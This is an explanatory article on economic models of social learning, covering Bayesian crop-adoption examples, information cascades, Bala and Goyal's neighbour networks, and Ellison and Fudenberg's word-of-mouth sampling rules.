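# Learning from a random sample of neighbours: how social learning spreads innovations, how fast, and when it fails

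## The decision problem and what people can observe

In economics, social learning means changing one's beliefs after observing what other people choose, how their choices turn out, or what they say about them. Economists use it to explain how farmers adopt new seed and how shoppers settle on a brand. They ask whether a population ends up using the better option, and how long that takes. The answers depend on seemingly minor details, such as whether a newcomer learns what other people chose or only how they fared, so different models make different predictions.

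A farmer grows a familiar crop that succeeds in half of all seasons. A merchant offers her a new crop that succeeds either 55 percent or 45 percent of the time, and nobody knows which. The familiar crop is the safe option because its success rate is known. The unknown fact, here whether the new crop's success rate is 55 or 45 percent, is called the state of the world. *Learning from Neighbors* (Bala and Goyal, 1996) uses these numbers to simulate a village of four hundred farmers.

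### Earning against learning

Let μ be the probability she gives to the new crop being the good kind. Her chance of success with it this season is then 0.45 + 0.1μ, which exceeds one half exactly when μ does. If only this season matters, she therefore plants the new crop when μ is above one half. Economists call this myopic choice, because she takes the option with the highest expected payoff now and ignores what she would learn from trying the new crop.

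Suppose μ is 48 percent. The farmer then gives the new crop a 49.8 percent chance of success, so if she is myopic, she stays with the old one. She learns nothing about the new crop from the old crop's harvests, so μ is still 48 percent next year, and she never switches.

A farmer who looks ahead may have reason to try the new crop, even though one trial lowers her expected success by 0.2 of a percentage point. If the trial succeeds, as it does about half the time, her belief rises to 53 percent and her expected success with the new crop rises to 50.3 percent. If she would then grow it for two more seasons, she gains 0.3 of a point in each. Halving the total gain to account for the chance that the trial fails leaves 0.3 of a point, which is more than the 0.2 she gives up by trying. With more seasons ahead, trying could be worthwhile even if her initial belief were below 48 percent. *Information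 Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes this as the explore/exploit trade-off.

Bala and Goyal assume that farmers are myopic, mostly for tractability. Farmers who looked ahead would have a reason to experiment strategically, taking into account what their neighbours were going to find out, and this would be hard to separate from the effect of who observes whom.

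### Updating on a harvest

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. If she gives the good kind probability μ, her odds on it are μ/(1 − μ), so 60 percent is odds of 1.5. The good crop succeeds 55/45 times as often as the bad one, and therefore each success multiplies her odds by 55/45, or about 1.22. The bad crop fails 55/45 times as often as the good one, and each failure divides her odds by the same number. After any run of harvests:

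new odds = old odds × (55/45)^(successes − failures)

Only the lead of successes over failures counts. Twelve successes and ten failures move her exactly as far as two successes and no failures.

This makes learning alone very slow. Starting from even odds, she needs fifteen more successes than failures to be 95 percent sure that the crop is good. A good crop adds one to this lead every ten plantings on average, so she should expect to wait about 150 seasons. Bala and Goyal's simulated farmers also see the harvests on the eight plots around their own. If she does too, and all nine plots carry the new crop, the expected wait falls to about seventeen seasons.

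Myopic choice can also make her abandon the better crop for good. If she starts out 60 percent confident in the new crop and plants it, her odds are still just above one when failures outnumber successes by two. A third net failure lowers them to 0.82, and she goes back to the old crop and gets no further evidence. If the new crop is better, the probability that her record at some point falls three behind, so that she gives it up permanently, is (45/55)³, or about 55 percent. Neighbours' results make this less likely but don't rule it out. Bala and Goyal point out that in any finite society, a long enough run of early bad luck can strike everyone at once and send them all back to the inferior option.

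### Information cascades

A farmer can see her neighbours' choices as well as their harvests, and the best-known models of the early 1990s dealt with choices alone. An information cascade begins when a person's best move is to follow those before her whatever her own information suggests. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of two restaurants, A and B, where people think A is 51 percent likely to be the better one. A hundred diners arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private hint. Ninety-nine of the hints favour B, but the one diner whose hint favours A comes first, and she goes to A. The second diner infers the first one's hint, which cancels her own, so she goes by the 51 percent and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem. All hundred eat at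 A. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often such a queue settles on the wrong choice. By their formula, if each hint is right 60 percent of the time, the queue goes wrong in about 37 percent of cases. A person who ignored everybody would be wrong 40 percent of the time, so watching the others gains her almost nothing. If people could see each other's hints instead of each other's choices, latecomers would almost surely choose correctly.

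The diners in these models see every earlier choice, in order, but farmers seldom can. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, kept the rational reasoning but had each newcomer ask a few others which option they chose and how satisfied they are. Their evidence includes a study of pineapple farmers in Ghana, most of whom know only what a handful of other farmers are doing. They suspected that asking around would make herding less likely, because people who have talked to different neighbours no longer share one history that a single early arrival can sway.

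### Four modelling choices

Moving from a full public record to a few conversations changes more than one assumption, and it helps to take the assumptions apart.

Models of social learning differ in whom people observe. In Bala and Goyal's model, each person has a fixed set of neighbours and sees their choices and results year after year. Good or bad luck then stays local, and its effect depends on where in the network it falls. Under random sampling, each decision-maker instead draws a fixed number of people afresh from the whole population. This sample size is usually written N where she sees choices and K where she sees only outcomes. Individual samples vary a lot. For example, if 30 percent of farmers grow the new crop, a newcomer who asks three farmers at random has a 34 percent chance of finding no grower. But in a very large population the variation averages out. Pei (2021) explains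 in the lecture slides *Social Learning with Finite Samples and a Continuum of Players* that the share of people using the new option then follows a definite path in each state of the world, which makes these models much easier to solve.

What a farmer observes matters at least as much, and we can use odds to measure how much. Suppose that, some years after the new crop arrives, 70 percent of farmers would be growing it if it were good and 40 percent if it were bad. Our farmer meets another farmer at random.

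- She learns only that he grows the new crop. Her odds on its being good go up by a factor of 70/40, or 1.75. Had he been growing the old crop, they would have halved.
- She learns that he grows it and that his harvest succeeded. Her odds go up by 1.75 × 1.22, or about 2.1.
- She learns only that his harvest succeeded, with no idea which crop it was. Success has a 53.5 percent chance in the good state and 48 percent in the bad one, so her odds rise by a factor of just 1.11.

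Here she learns more from seeing only a neighbour's choice than from seeing a harvest on a plot she knows to carry the new crop, because his choice reflects everything he had heard before he made it. This depends on the 70 and the 40 being far apart. In the first years, when adopters know no more than anyone else, the two shares are close together and she learns almost nothing from a choice.

To do that sum she has to know the 70 and the 40, and the models differ in how they assume people infer. Banerjee and Fudenberg assume that she does know them. In their model, everyone knows what share of the population would be using each option in each state, but not which state holds. This is a demanding assumption. Bala and Goyal assume less. Their farmers apply Bayes' rule to every harvest they see but infer nothing from a neighbour's choice to plant the crop. Ellison and Fudenberg, in *Word-of-Mouth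 Communication and Social Learning* (1995), drop Bayes' rule and let people follow a naive rule of thumb. The whole population may still come to use the better option, and this tends to happen when each person asks only a few others. Good outcomes in this literature therefore don't depend on unrealistic reasoning powers, though such powers do change which outcomes are possible.

The remaining modelling choice is whether people decide once or repeatedly. Bala and Goyal's farmers choose every season and remember what they have seen. In Banerjee and Fudenberg's model, a fixed fraction of the population is replaced each period, and each newcomer makes one permanent choice. The model is meant for decisions that are hard to undo, such as contraception or a move to a new database. No individual builds up evidence over time, so the population's only record of the past is the number of people using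 each option, which the next newcomers sample. A person who will never choose again loses nothing by choosing myopically and ignoring what a trial could teach, but people who would have asked her about it later lose that information.

The table compares the main models. The bottom row is a 2018 model by the economist Alexander Wolitzky, which Pei's slides present alongside Banerjee and Fudenberg's.

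| Model | Who is observed | What is observed | How people infer | How often they choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade models (1992) | Everyone who chose earlier | Choices | Bayes' rule | Once |
| Bala and Goyal | Fixed neighbours | Choices and results | Bayes' rule, on results only | Every period |
| Ellison and Fudenberg | A random few | Choices and recent results | Rule of thumb | Repeatedly |
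| Banerjee and Fudenberg | A random sample of N | Choices, often with a report of satisfaction | Bayes' rule | Once |
| Wolitzky | A random sample of K | Results only | Bayes' rule | Once |

### Reaching the better option, and reaching it soon

Complete learning means that in the long run everyone uses the best option. The theorems in the published version of *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) are mainly about this property. It concerns what people do, so a population can reach it while some members remain unsure why they are right. The speed of learning is how quickly the share of people using the best option approaches its long-run level, whatever that level is.

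A population can eventually learn the right choice but take very long to do so. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers queues like the one outside the restaurants, but with private hints that are occasionally very strong. Someone with a strong enough hint eventually breaks any run of wrong choices, so the queue is certain to settle on the right one. But the expected time until the last mistake can be infinite, because people choose for their own benefit and not to inform those behind them. As opinion becomes more settled, fewer of their choices depend on their private hints. An observer with a few decades of data might be unable to tell such slow learning from learning that had stopped.

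People can also do well when learning is incomplete. Pei shows that when each newcomer asks just one person and nearly everyone already uses the better option, the newcomer does best to copy, provided that no private information is strong enough to outweigh what she saw. The shares then stay fixed, so a village where 95 percent use the better option remains at 95 percent. A farmer with twenty seasons left would still rather live there than in a village that takes a century to get everyone onto the better crop.

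The main empirical puzzle for the theory is that useful innovations tend to spread slowly. The adoption curve, which plots the share of the population using the innovation against time, is typically S-shaped. It stays low for a long time, rises steeply, then levels off slowly. Griliches's work on hybrid corn in the 1950s is the classic record of this pattern. Yet it can take little time to gather enough evidence to judge an innovation. If all four hundred of Bala and Goyal's farmers planted the new crop for a single season and pooled their harvests, a good crop would on average show forty more successes than failures, which is odds of about three thousand to one in its favour. In their simulation, only about one farmer in a hundred was willing to plant it at the start, each saw just the eight plots around her own, and adoption was nearly complete only after some two hundred seasons.

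## Learning from a fixed set of neighbours

In Bala and Goyal's general model, as in their simulated village, each person sees the full record of choices and results of a fixed, finite set of neighbours, and nothing of anyone else's. The set includes her, since she remembers her own results. Observation can go one way, as when many farmers follow a research station's results but its staff do not see the farmers' results.

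Bala and Goyal assume only that the society is connected, meaning that a chain of people, each observing the next, leads from any person to any other. A row of farmers who each see the plots on either side is connected, and so is a firm in which people see only their boss and their subordinates.

### One season at a time

Each season, every farmer plants whichever crop looks better to her. After the harvest, she applies the 55/45 rule to every plot in her neighbourhood planted with the new crop. Farmers may start with different beliefs, as long as nobody is certain either way.

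Imagine a farmer who is 60 percent confident in the new crop and has one neighbour on each side, all three of whom plant it. If two of the three plots succeed, her odds rise from 1.5 to 1.83, which puts her confidence at 65 percent. If all three fail, she goes back to the old crop after one season. But she can still see her neighbours' plots, so if either neighbour keeps planting the new crop, she may switch again after seeing his results.

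The farmer takes no account of why her neighbours plant what they do. Suppose one neighbour has a good harvest with the new crop and then drops it. A careful reasoner would suspect that he had seen the crop fail on plots she can't see, but she records only his one success. Goyal (2015), in *Networks in Economics*, explains that this assumption keeps the model tractable, because it is very hard to work out what a neighbour must have seen, and what his neighbours must have seen before that. The rule wastes information but doesn't bias her, because every harvest she counts is real and she counts it only once.

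### Why everyone ends up equally well off

Bala and Goyal's most general result is that everyone in a connected society has the same expected payoff in the long run (Theorem 3.2 in their July 1996 working paper). It holds for any finite number of options and any connected pattern of links.

Each person's belief eventually settles down. A farmer who is 60 percent confident expects the new crop to succeed with probability 0.51. A success would raise her confidence to 64.7 percent and a failure would lower it to 55.1 percent, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is 60 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the expected new belief always equals the current one, since if she could predict that the evidence would raise her belief, she should have raised it already. By the martingale convergence theorem, a quantity with this property that stays between fixed limits must converge. It need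 not converge to the truth, because a farmer who gives up at 45 percent and never sees the new crop again stays at 45 percent.

Now suppose that she keeps coming back to some crop forever. She then sees an endless series of harvests from it, and by the law of large numbers she learns how often it succeeds. So her expected payoff in the long run is the true payoff of the crop she grows, though she may still be wrong about crops she has given up.

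Now suppose Ann watches Ben. If Ben grows one crop for ever, Ann sees endless harvests from his plot too, and learns the true payoff of his crop as well as her own. If his were better, she would switch, so in the long run she does at least as well as Ben.

Because the society is connected, a chain of watchers leads from Ann to any other villager, say Carl, so Ann does at least as well as Carl. Another chain leads from Carl back to Ann, so he does at least as well as she does, and their payoffs must be equal.

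If the two crops have different success rates, equal payoffs mean that everyone plants the same one, as Bala and Goyal point out in the published version. The village can't stay forever with 95 percent of farmers on the better crop and 5 percent on the worse. Such a split can last when each newcomer asks one random person and never chooses again, but here some of the 5 percent would see better results next door every year.

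The result doesn't depend on the farmers' naive way of learning. The economists Gale and Kariv studied fully Bayesian people who each receive one private hint and then watch their neighbours' choices. According to *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks* (2012), they found that neighbours who settle on different choices must be indifferent between them. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (2021) makes a similar argument about speed. A person can always copy what her neighbour did last period, so her chance of error must shrink at least as fast as his, and in a connected network everyone learns at the same rate.

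These results describe the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. In one example, four hundred farmers form a ring, and each sees the plots on either side. All are 49 percent confident in the new crop except one enthusiast, who plants it every season. Her two neighbours will join her once they have seen one more success than failures on her plot. The crop succeeds 55 percent of the time, so this takes ten seasons on average. Until they join, the farmers beyond them see no results from the new crop. At an average of ten seasons or more per farmer, the crop takes at least two thousand seasons to spread round the ring.

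### How a village gives up on the better crop

Because the farmers end up with equal payoffs, everybody will eventually plant the better crop if even one farmer plants it forever. The village therefore fails to adopt it only if every farmer abandons it.

We can work out how likely this is for a farmer on her own. Suppose the new crop is the good kind, and let q be the probability that her failures at some point outnumber her successes by one. Either her first harvest fails, with probability 0.45, or it succeeds, and then her record has to drop by one twice over. So

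q = 0.45 + 0.55q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 45/55. With a good crop, successes outnumber failures by a growing margin over time, so there is some chance that her record never falls behind, and q must be 45/55, or about 0.82. Each further drop of one has the same probability, so the probability that her record ever falls m behind is (45/55)^m. How many net failures she will tolerate depends on how confident she was at the start.

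| Starting belief in the new crop | Net failures before she quits (m) | Chance that she abandons a good crop for good |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 55 percent | 1 | 0.82 |
| 60 to 65 percent | 3 | 0.55 |
| 69 to 73 percent | 5 | 0.37 |
| 86 to 88 percent | 10 | 0.13 |
| about 98 percent | 20 | 0.02 |

Her chance of abandoning a good crop is at most the odds she initially gives against it, and usually close to them. If she starts out 75 percent confident, she gives odds of one to three against the crop, so she wrongly abandons it nearly a third of the time. The crop's quality hardly affects this chance. If the good kind succeeded 57 percent of the time and the bad kind 43 percent, she would see fewer failures, but each would lower her confidence more.

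In a finite village, this can happen to everyone at once. Take ten farmers in a ring, all 60 percent confident. If all ten fail in the first season, each of them sees three failures and quits, and nobody is left to show them that they were wrong. The probability of this is 0.45^10, about one in three thousand. Bala and Goyal's general argument relies on a run of failures long enough to discourage even the most confident person, and it establishes only that the risk is never zero. The probability that four hundred farmers all fail at once is about 2 × 10^-139. The real risk is larger, because growers can also quit a few at a time.

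### The Royal Family

Bala and Goyal constructed an example in which the risk persists even in an infinite society, where infinitely many farmers try the crop.

Farmers live along an endless line, and each sees her own plot and the plots on either side. Everyone also sees the same five farmers, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. The new crop is the good kind, and every farmer starts out between 50 and 59.9 percent confident that it is, so everyone plants it in the first season. About 55 percent of the infinitely many plots succeed, and anyone who could see them all would know at once that the crop is good.

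However, there is a probability of 0.45^5, or about 0.018, that the five royal plots all fail. Every farmer on the line then sees those five failures and at most three successes from the plots around her, so failures outnumber successes by at least two. Two net failures divide her odds by (55/45)², or 1.49, which takes them below one if she was less than 59.9 percent confident to begin with. Everyone goes back to the old crop in the second season. After that nobody produces any evidence about the new crop, so the society uses the worse option for ever.

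Without the links to the five, each farmer sees only the plots next door, and learning is complete. The extra links therefore make the society worse off, even though each one carries information. Bala and Goyal think it is common for many people to watch the same few sources. For example, farmers watch a few large farms and research laboratories, shoppers read the same consumer magazine, and researchers follow the pioneers of their field.

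With a somewhat larger Royal Family, the risk rises above 1.8 percent. Everyone quits after the first season whenever royal failures outnumber royal successes by five or more. The probability of this is 7.7 percent with fifteen royals and 9.6 percent with twenty-five. The risk falls only when the family is much larger, because the royals' average result then becomes reliable. With four hundred royals, it is about 1 percent. Bala and Goyal's simulations had a hundred people, including between one and ten royals. The society ended up with the worse option up to 20 percent of the time, and when the family was small, adding royals tended to raise the risk.

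People who reason perfectly and plan ahead can fail in the same way as the farmers, who learn more simply. *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks* (2012) describes a version of the Royal Family network in which each person receives one private hint and then sees only other people's choices. Members of the public see their next-door neighbours and all the royals, and one royal sees one member of the public. If every royal's hint happens to be wrong, the royals all choose wrongly at the start, and their agreement outweighs anything else a member of the public knows. The probability of failure does not shrink to zero, however large the public is. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that the public's early choices still reflect their own hints, but this information never spreads. Royal Family networks were also more likely to sustain a wrong consensus in a laboratory experiment by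 Choi, Goyal and colleagues, described in *Learning in Networks*.

### Local independence

When everyone watches the same five plots, everyone is exposed to the same luck. Bala and Goyal's condition for successful learning is that enough people have separate luck. They call two people locally independent if no one is observed by both. On the line without the Royal Family, farmer 3 sees plots 2, 3 and 4, and farmer 6 sees plots 5, 6 and 7, so the two are locally independent. The same is true of any two farmers in the sequence 3, 6, 9 and so on.

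Suppose one of these farmers starts out in favour of the new crop. The probability that successes on a given plot never fall behind failures is 1 − 45/55, or about 18 percent. The probability λ that this is true of all three plots she sees is 0.18 cubed, or about 0.6 percent. In that case she never sees more failures than successes, whichever seasons her neighbours plant the new crop in, and so she plants it for ever.

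For locally independent farmers these strokes of luck are independent, because they involve different plots. The probability that none of n such farmers is lucky is therefore (1 − λ)^n. One lucky farmer is enough to save everybody, since in a connected society nobody can do worse than she does in the long run. So the probability that the society ends up with the worse option is at most

(1 − λ)^n

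This is Theorem 4.1 in the 1996 paper. With λ at 0.6 percent, the limit is 55 percent for a hundred locally independent farmers, about a quarter of a percent for a thousand, and zero for infinitely many. This value of λ is very cautious, because a farmer may well keep planting the crop even if a plot she sees falls behind for a while.

Bala and Goyal simulated rings of different sizes, in which each person sees the people on either side, to measure how the risk of failure falls as the number of people grows. The probability of failure dropped quickly, and by roughly the same proportion for each person added. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of this probability had an R² above 0.99 when results were successes or failures, and between 0.94 and 0.98 when they followed a normal distribution. This supports the exponential form. Bala and Goyal also take it as a sign that their limit is tight,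 but a straight line could fit just as well if the probability fell much faster than λ implies.

Everyone can still end up planting the better crop when there are some celebrities. Suppose that only the farmers on one half of the line can see the Royal Family. The other half still contains infinitely many locally independent farmers, so some of them plant the better crop for ever. Their results then spread from neighbour to neighbour until the farmers who can see the Royal Family have adopted the better crop too.

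The theorem depends heavily on people's initial beliefs. If every farmer begins by preferring the old crop, nobody ever tries the new one, however many farmers there are. The theorem therefore requires the locally independent people to be sufficiently optimistic about the best option. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) describes Bala and Goyal's assumptions about beliefs as strong and as more or less ensuring that myopic choice works well.

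This matters less when there are several unknown crops and no safe one. A farmer who starts with the second-best crop and grows it for years learns its true success rate, but her opinion of the crops she hasn't seen doesn't change. If she thinks the best crop would beat that rate, she eventually tries it. Theorem 4.2 gives a limit of the same form here, as long as results from one crop reveal nothing about the others. Farmers then only need to think well enough of the best crop to try it once the others have disappointed them.

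Later researchers reached similar conclusions with different models. Goyal describes work by Golub and Jackson in which people average their neighbours' opinions, and a large society learns the truth only if each person's influence shrinks towards zero as the society grows. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, each person chooses once, in turn, after seeing the choices of a sample of earlier people. They settle on the best option if the samples keep shifting towards newer people, so that no early group is observed for ever.

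### Learning when everyone watches the same few

Bala and Goyal also give two conditions under which a society with a Royal Family learns anyway.

The first is that people's initial beliefs are extremely varied. For any degree of confidence short of certainty, someone must be at least that confident in the new crop and someone else at least that confident in the old one, because nobody knows in advance which group will be right. By the shortcut above, a farmer who starts out 99.9 percent sure of a good crop has at most about a one in a thousand chance of giving it up, however many plots she watches, including royal ones. If she sticks with the crop, the others eventually follow. Since there is always someone more confident still, the probability that the whole society fails is zero. Bala and Goyal concede that this is a strong assumption, because one extremely confident farmer does practically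 all of the society's learning.

It is not enough for everyone to be very optimistic if their optimism has a limit. Bala and Goyal show this with an option that can only produce losses, where small losses are mildly encouraging and there is no limit to how large a loss can be. If everyone's confidence stays below some fixed level, however high, a large enough loss for a single royal can make them all abandon the option.

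The other remedy instead requires that good results can be arbitrarily persuasive. This is impossible if farmers observe only success or failure, because a success never multiplies a farmer's odds by more than 55/45. Suppose instead that farmers measure their yields, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and an average of 55 if the crop is good and 45 if it is bad. A yield of y then multiplies a farmer's odds by e^((y − 50)/10). If all five royals get a yield of 40, everyone's odds fall by a factor of about 150, but a farmer whose own yield is 100 gains a factor of about 150, which offsets this. Only about three farmers in a million have a harvest that good, but an infinite society has infinitely many of them, and enough go on to do well that some plant the crop for ever. This is Proposition 4.1 in the 1996 paper.

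In a village of a few hundred people, there may be no such harvest. And for many decisions the result is only a success or a failure, as when a contraceptive works or doesn't.

### When two options are equally good

Different groups can use different crops and still earn the same in the long run, provided that the crops are equally good. To find out when this happens, Bala and Goyal studied a society with two camps and two crops. People don't know whether each crop is the high type, which succeeds with some probability π above one half, or the low type, which succeeds with probability 1 − π. Both crops are the high type, but one camp starts out preferring the first crop and the other camp the second.

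Everyone in a camp sees everyone else in it. In each camp, η people also see their η counterparts in the other camp. Someone who sees both camps observes successes with both crops, but she sees many more plots growing her own. Evidence in favour of her own crop therefore builds up faster, and she has no reason to change. She eventually knows that both crops are good. The rest of her camp never sees the other crop, so they never learn that it is good.

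Proposition 5.1 in the 1996 paper shows that both camps can, with positive probability, keep to their own crops forever if each camp has more than η/(2π − 1) people without outside contacts. Here η is the number of people in each camp with outside contacts, and π is the probability that a crop succeeds. With ten people in each camp, the condition holds for up to three people with outside contacts per camp if the crops succeed 75 percent of the time, and for at most one if they succeed 60 percent of the time.

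In Bala and Goyal's simulations of a twenty-person society, a lower success rate made both crops more likely to survive when the number of cross-links was held fixed. The condition above suggests the opposite, but it is stricter than necessary because the proof allows for the possibility that outsiders never have a bad harvest. Lower success rates favoured coexistence in the simulations because a harvest reveals less when π is close to one half, so it takes more harvests to overcome the camps' initial disagreement. Coexistence also became less likely as the number of cross-links increased.

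When everyone can see everyone, the whole society settles on a single crop after a finite time (Proposition 5.2). Everyone has the same evidence, so the two camps growing different crops differ only in their starting beliefs. While both crops are grown, the balance of evidence between them wanders with no tendency to favour either. Sooner or later it wanders far enough to outweigh one camp's initial preference, and that camp switches. Then only one crop produces results. Because it is a good crop, most of these are favourable, and the evidence for it tends to grow. A run of failures may lead people to try the other crop again, but eventually everyone settles on one crop for good, and which one depends on chance.

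A less artificial pattern of links produces a result similar to the two camps. Bala and Goyal ran their grid of four hundred farmers again with four crops, two of which tied for best with a 60 percent success rate. The farmers' starting crops were roughly random. Clusters formed quickly, the less profitable crops disappeared, and both of the best crops survived in separate blocks of neighbouring farms.

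In *Conformism and diversity under social learning*, Bala and Goyal (2001) let people's tastes differ. They find that whether competing technologies can coexist depends on both how much tastes differ and who interacts with whom. An earlier version with the same title (Goyal and Bala, 1998) deals mainly with the pattern of links. As with the two camps, everyone settles on one technology when information is public, but two can survive if people interact more within their own groups than across them.

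Differences in taste matter because the equal-payoff result depends on people wanting the same thing. If Ann grows fodder for her cows and Ben grows grain to sell, his success may give her no reason to copy him, even after years of watching. According to the 1996 paper, the result still holds within each group of people with the same tastes, as long as its members are connected to one another without going through outsiders. Dairy farmers then end up as well off as one another, as do grain farmers, and the two groups may grow different crops for ever. But if two dairy farmers are connected only through a grain farmer, one may discover an excellent fodder crop that the grain farmer never plants, and the other may never hear of it.

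## Asking a few people at random and following a simple rule

Bala and Goyal's farmers watch the same neighbours every year and remember every harvest. In *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, by the economists Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg, people instead ask a few strangers how they did this season, choose whatever did best on average, and forget the answers. How well this works for the whole population depends on how many people each person asks.

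### The rule

Farmers in a very large population choose between two crops. Each season a fraction α of them reconsider their choice, and the rest plant the same crop again. A farmer who reconsiders asks N others, drawn at random, which crop they grew and how much they harvested. She averages the harvests for each crop, including her own, and plants the crop with the higher average.

Suppose she grew the old crop, harvested 52 sacks and then asked three farmers. Two of them grew the old crop and harvested 47 and 51, and the third grew the new crop and harvested 58. The old crop's average, including her own harvest, is 50, so she switches, even though only one of the four harvests was of the new crop. If all three had grown the old crop, she would have stayed with it, because she can't switch to a crop that nobody in her sample grows.

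Harvests depend on two kinds of luck. Personal luck differs from farm to farm and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Weather and pests affect everyone who grows the same crop. This common shock puts the better crop ahead by θ in a fraction p of seasons, where p is above one half, and behind by θ in the rest. A farmer who asks a thousand people can average out their personal luck, but she still can't tell whether this season's weather was typical.

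### When a crop has almost disappeared

We can find out whether the population will agree on one crop by looking at what happens to a crop that hardly anyone grows. If its share tends to recover whenever it gets small, the crop never dies out.

Suppose 1 percent of farmers grow the rare crop, and each farmer who reconsiders asks three others. About 3 percent of these farmers hear from someone who grows it, and another 1 percent grow it themselves, so about 4 percent have one harvest of the rare crop to compare with three of the common one. If θ is 0.74 times σ, then in a season that favours the common crop, the single harvest still beats the average of the other three 26 percent of the time through personal luck. So 4 × 0.26, or 1.04 percent, of those who reconsider choose the rare crop, and its share rises slightly even though the season favoured the common one.

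In general, about (N + 1)x of those who reconsider see a crop with a tiny share x. The difference between one harvest and the average of N others has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/N). The share is therefore multiplied each season by

1 − α + α(N + 1)Φ(±θ / (σ√(1 + 1/N)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The sign is plus in seasons that favour the rare crop and minus in the others.

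These factors multiply over many seasons, so the share's long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. With N = 1 and α = 0.5, a favourable season multiplies the share by 1.20 and an unfavourable one by 0.80. These factors average 1, but a favourable season followed by an unfavourable one leaves 96 percent of the original share. A rare crop can die out only if the average logarithm is negative. The table gives the results for α = 0.5 and θ/σ = 0.74.

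| N | Factor in a favourable season | Factor in an unfavourable season | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | Everyone grows the better crop if p is above 0.55. Below that, everyone grows the same crop, but it may be the worse one |
| 2 | 1.59 | 0.91 | Everyone grows the better crop if p is above 0.83. Below that, both crops survive |
| 3 | 1.98 | 1.02 | Both crops survive, whatever p is |
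| 10 | 4.68 | 1.82 | Both crops survive, whatever p is |

For N = 2, the logarithms of the two factors are 0.464 and −0.095. The worse crop has a favourable season with probability 1 − p, so it dies out if 0.464(1 − p) < 0.095p, that is, if p > 0.83.

When N is 3 or more, the worse crop survives even if p equals one, meaning that the weather favours the better crop every season. The worse crop's share stops growing at about 2.5 percent of farmers for N = 3 and about 16 percent for N = 10. The farmers who grow it keep changing, as some leave it and others take it up after hearing about one lucky harvest.

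The sample size needed to keep both crops in use depends on θ/σ. If θ/σ were 0.8 instead of 0.74, the worse crop could die out with N = 3, though only if p were above 0.98. With N = 10, θ/σ would have to exceed 1.4 before the worse crop could die out. However large the gap between the crops, a large enough N keeps both in use, because N + 1 grows without limit while the chance that a single lucky harvest wins never falls below Φ(−θ/σ). The fraction α has no effect on this, because a crop gains ground in its bad seasons exactly when (N + 1)Φ(−θ/(σ√(1 + 1/N))) is greater than one, which does not depend on α.

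### Why hearing more people can prevent agreement

The rule works well with N = 1 because the share of farmers growing each crop reflects past seasons that individual farmers have forgotten. A farmer who samples one person can compare the crops only if that person grows the other one. The share x growing the better crop therefore rises by about 0.2x(1 − x) in each of its good seasons and falls by about the same amount in each bad one. The ratio of its growers to everyone else rises by a factor of between 1.20 and 1.25 in a good season and falls by a similar factor in a bad one. This ratio thus acts as a running tally of good seasons minus bad ones, though no farmer keeps the tally or knows that it exists. The 55/45 rule similarly gives each of Bala and Goyal's farmers a tally of successes minus failures. If p is 0.8, the better crop needs about seventy-five seasons to go from 1 percent of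 farmers to 99 percent.

Farmers can still settle on the worse crop, because an early run of bad seasons can reduce the better crop's share to a level from which it doesn't recover. Oyarzun and Ruf (2012), in *Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates*, proved a general result for processes in which the best option's share, x, rises on average by at least a fixed multiple of x(1 − x). If the steps are small enough, the share converges to one with a probability as close to certainty as one likes. They also give an example of a learner who always improves on average but takes steps of a fixed size, and who may settle on the worse option for ever. For the farmers, the step size is α. If everyone reconsiders every season, N = 1 guarantees the better crop only when p is above 0.60. If a tenth do, p need only be above 0.51, but the better crop's share then takes nearly four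 hundred seasons to rise from 1 to 99 percent when p is 0.8.

Larger samples make people more likely to abandon the better crop. When 99 percent of farmers grow one crop, it has usually done better over many seasons. A farmer who grows it and asks ten people, nine of whom also grow it, compares the average of those nine harvests and her own with the tenth person's single harvest, ignoring how popular each crop is. The more people she asks, the more likely she is to find someone growing the rare crop, and one lucky report is enough to convert her.

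In *When Good News Fails in Evolution*, Wu (2026) models the rate at which people adopt an option as depending on two separate things: how often they come across it and how good it looks once they do. If people come across each option in proportion to its share of the population, the better-performing option spreads. If they come across it in proportion to the square root of its share, an option with 1 percent of users gets about 9 percent of the encounters, and no option can take over completely, however much better it is. If encounters depend on the square of the share, the same option gets about a hundredth of 1 percent of them, and whichever option is dominant stays dominant, even if it is worse.

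By this reasoning, Wu says that the 1995 model has a hidden bias in favour of popular options, since people can adopt only options that turn up in their samples. That is true compared with people who could try any crop at any time. But compared with farmers who each copy one random person, the averaging rule favours rare crops. If 1 percent of farmers grow a crop, it is among the crops that 4 percent of farmers compare when N is three, and about 10 percent when N is ten.

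The result that both crops survive also depends on a very large population. In a village of four hundred, a share of 1 percent means four growers. With N = 3, in a season that goes against their crop, each has roughly a one in four chance of giving it up without converting anyone else, so the chance that the crop disappears that season is about one in 250. No one can then rediscover it, because it would never appear in a sample. A finite village therefore eventually ends up with a single crop, possibly the worse one, though this may take an extremely long time.

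### Giving weight to popularity

In one variant in the 1995 paper, farmers take into account what most people grow instead of ignoring it, and this makes agreement on the better crop easier to reach. To see why, suppose that in the calculation for N = 3, a farmer adopts a crop with only one grower in her sample of four harvests if its harvest beats the others' average by at least half of σ. In an unfavourable season the rare crop's share is now multiplied by 0.78 instead of 1.02, and everyone ends up with the better crop if p is above 0.68.

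Farmers can also give popularity too much weight. If they require a lead of one σ, the population may settle on the worse crop whenever p is below 0.62. If they require a lead of 1.5σ, this can happen for any p up to 0.98, because a better crop that starts out rare hardly spreads even in good seasons.

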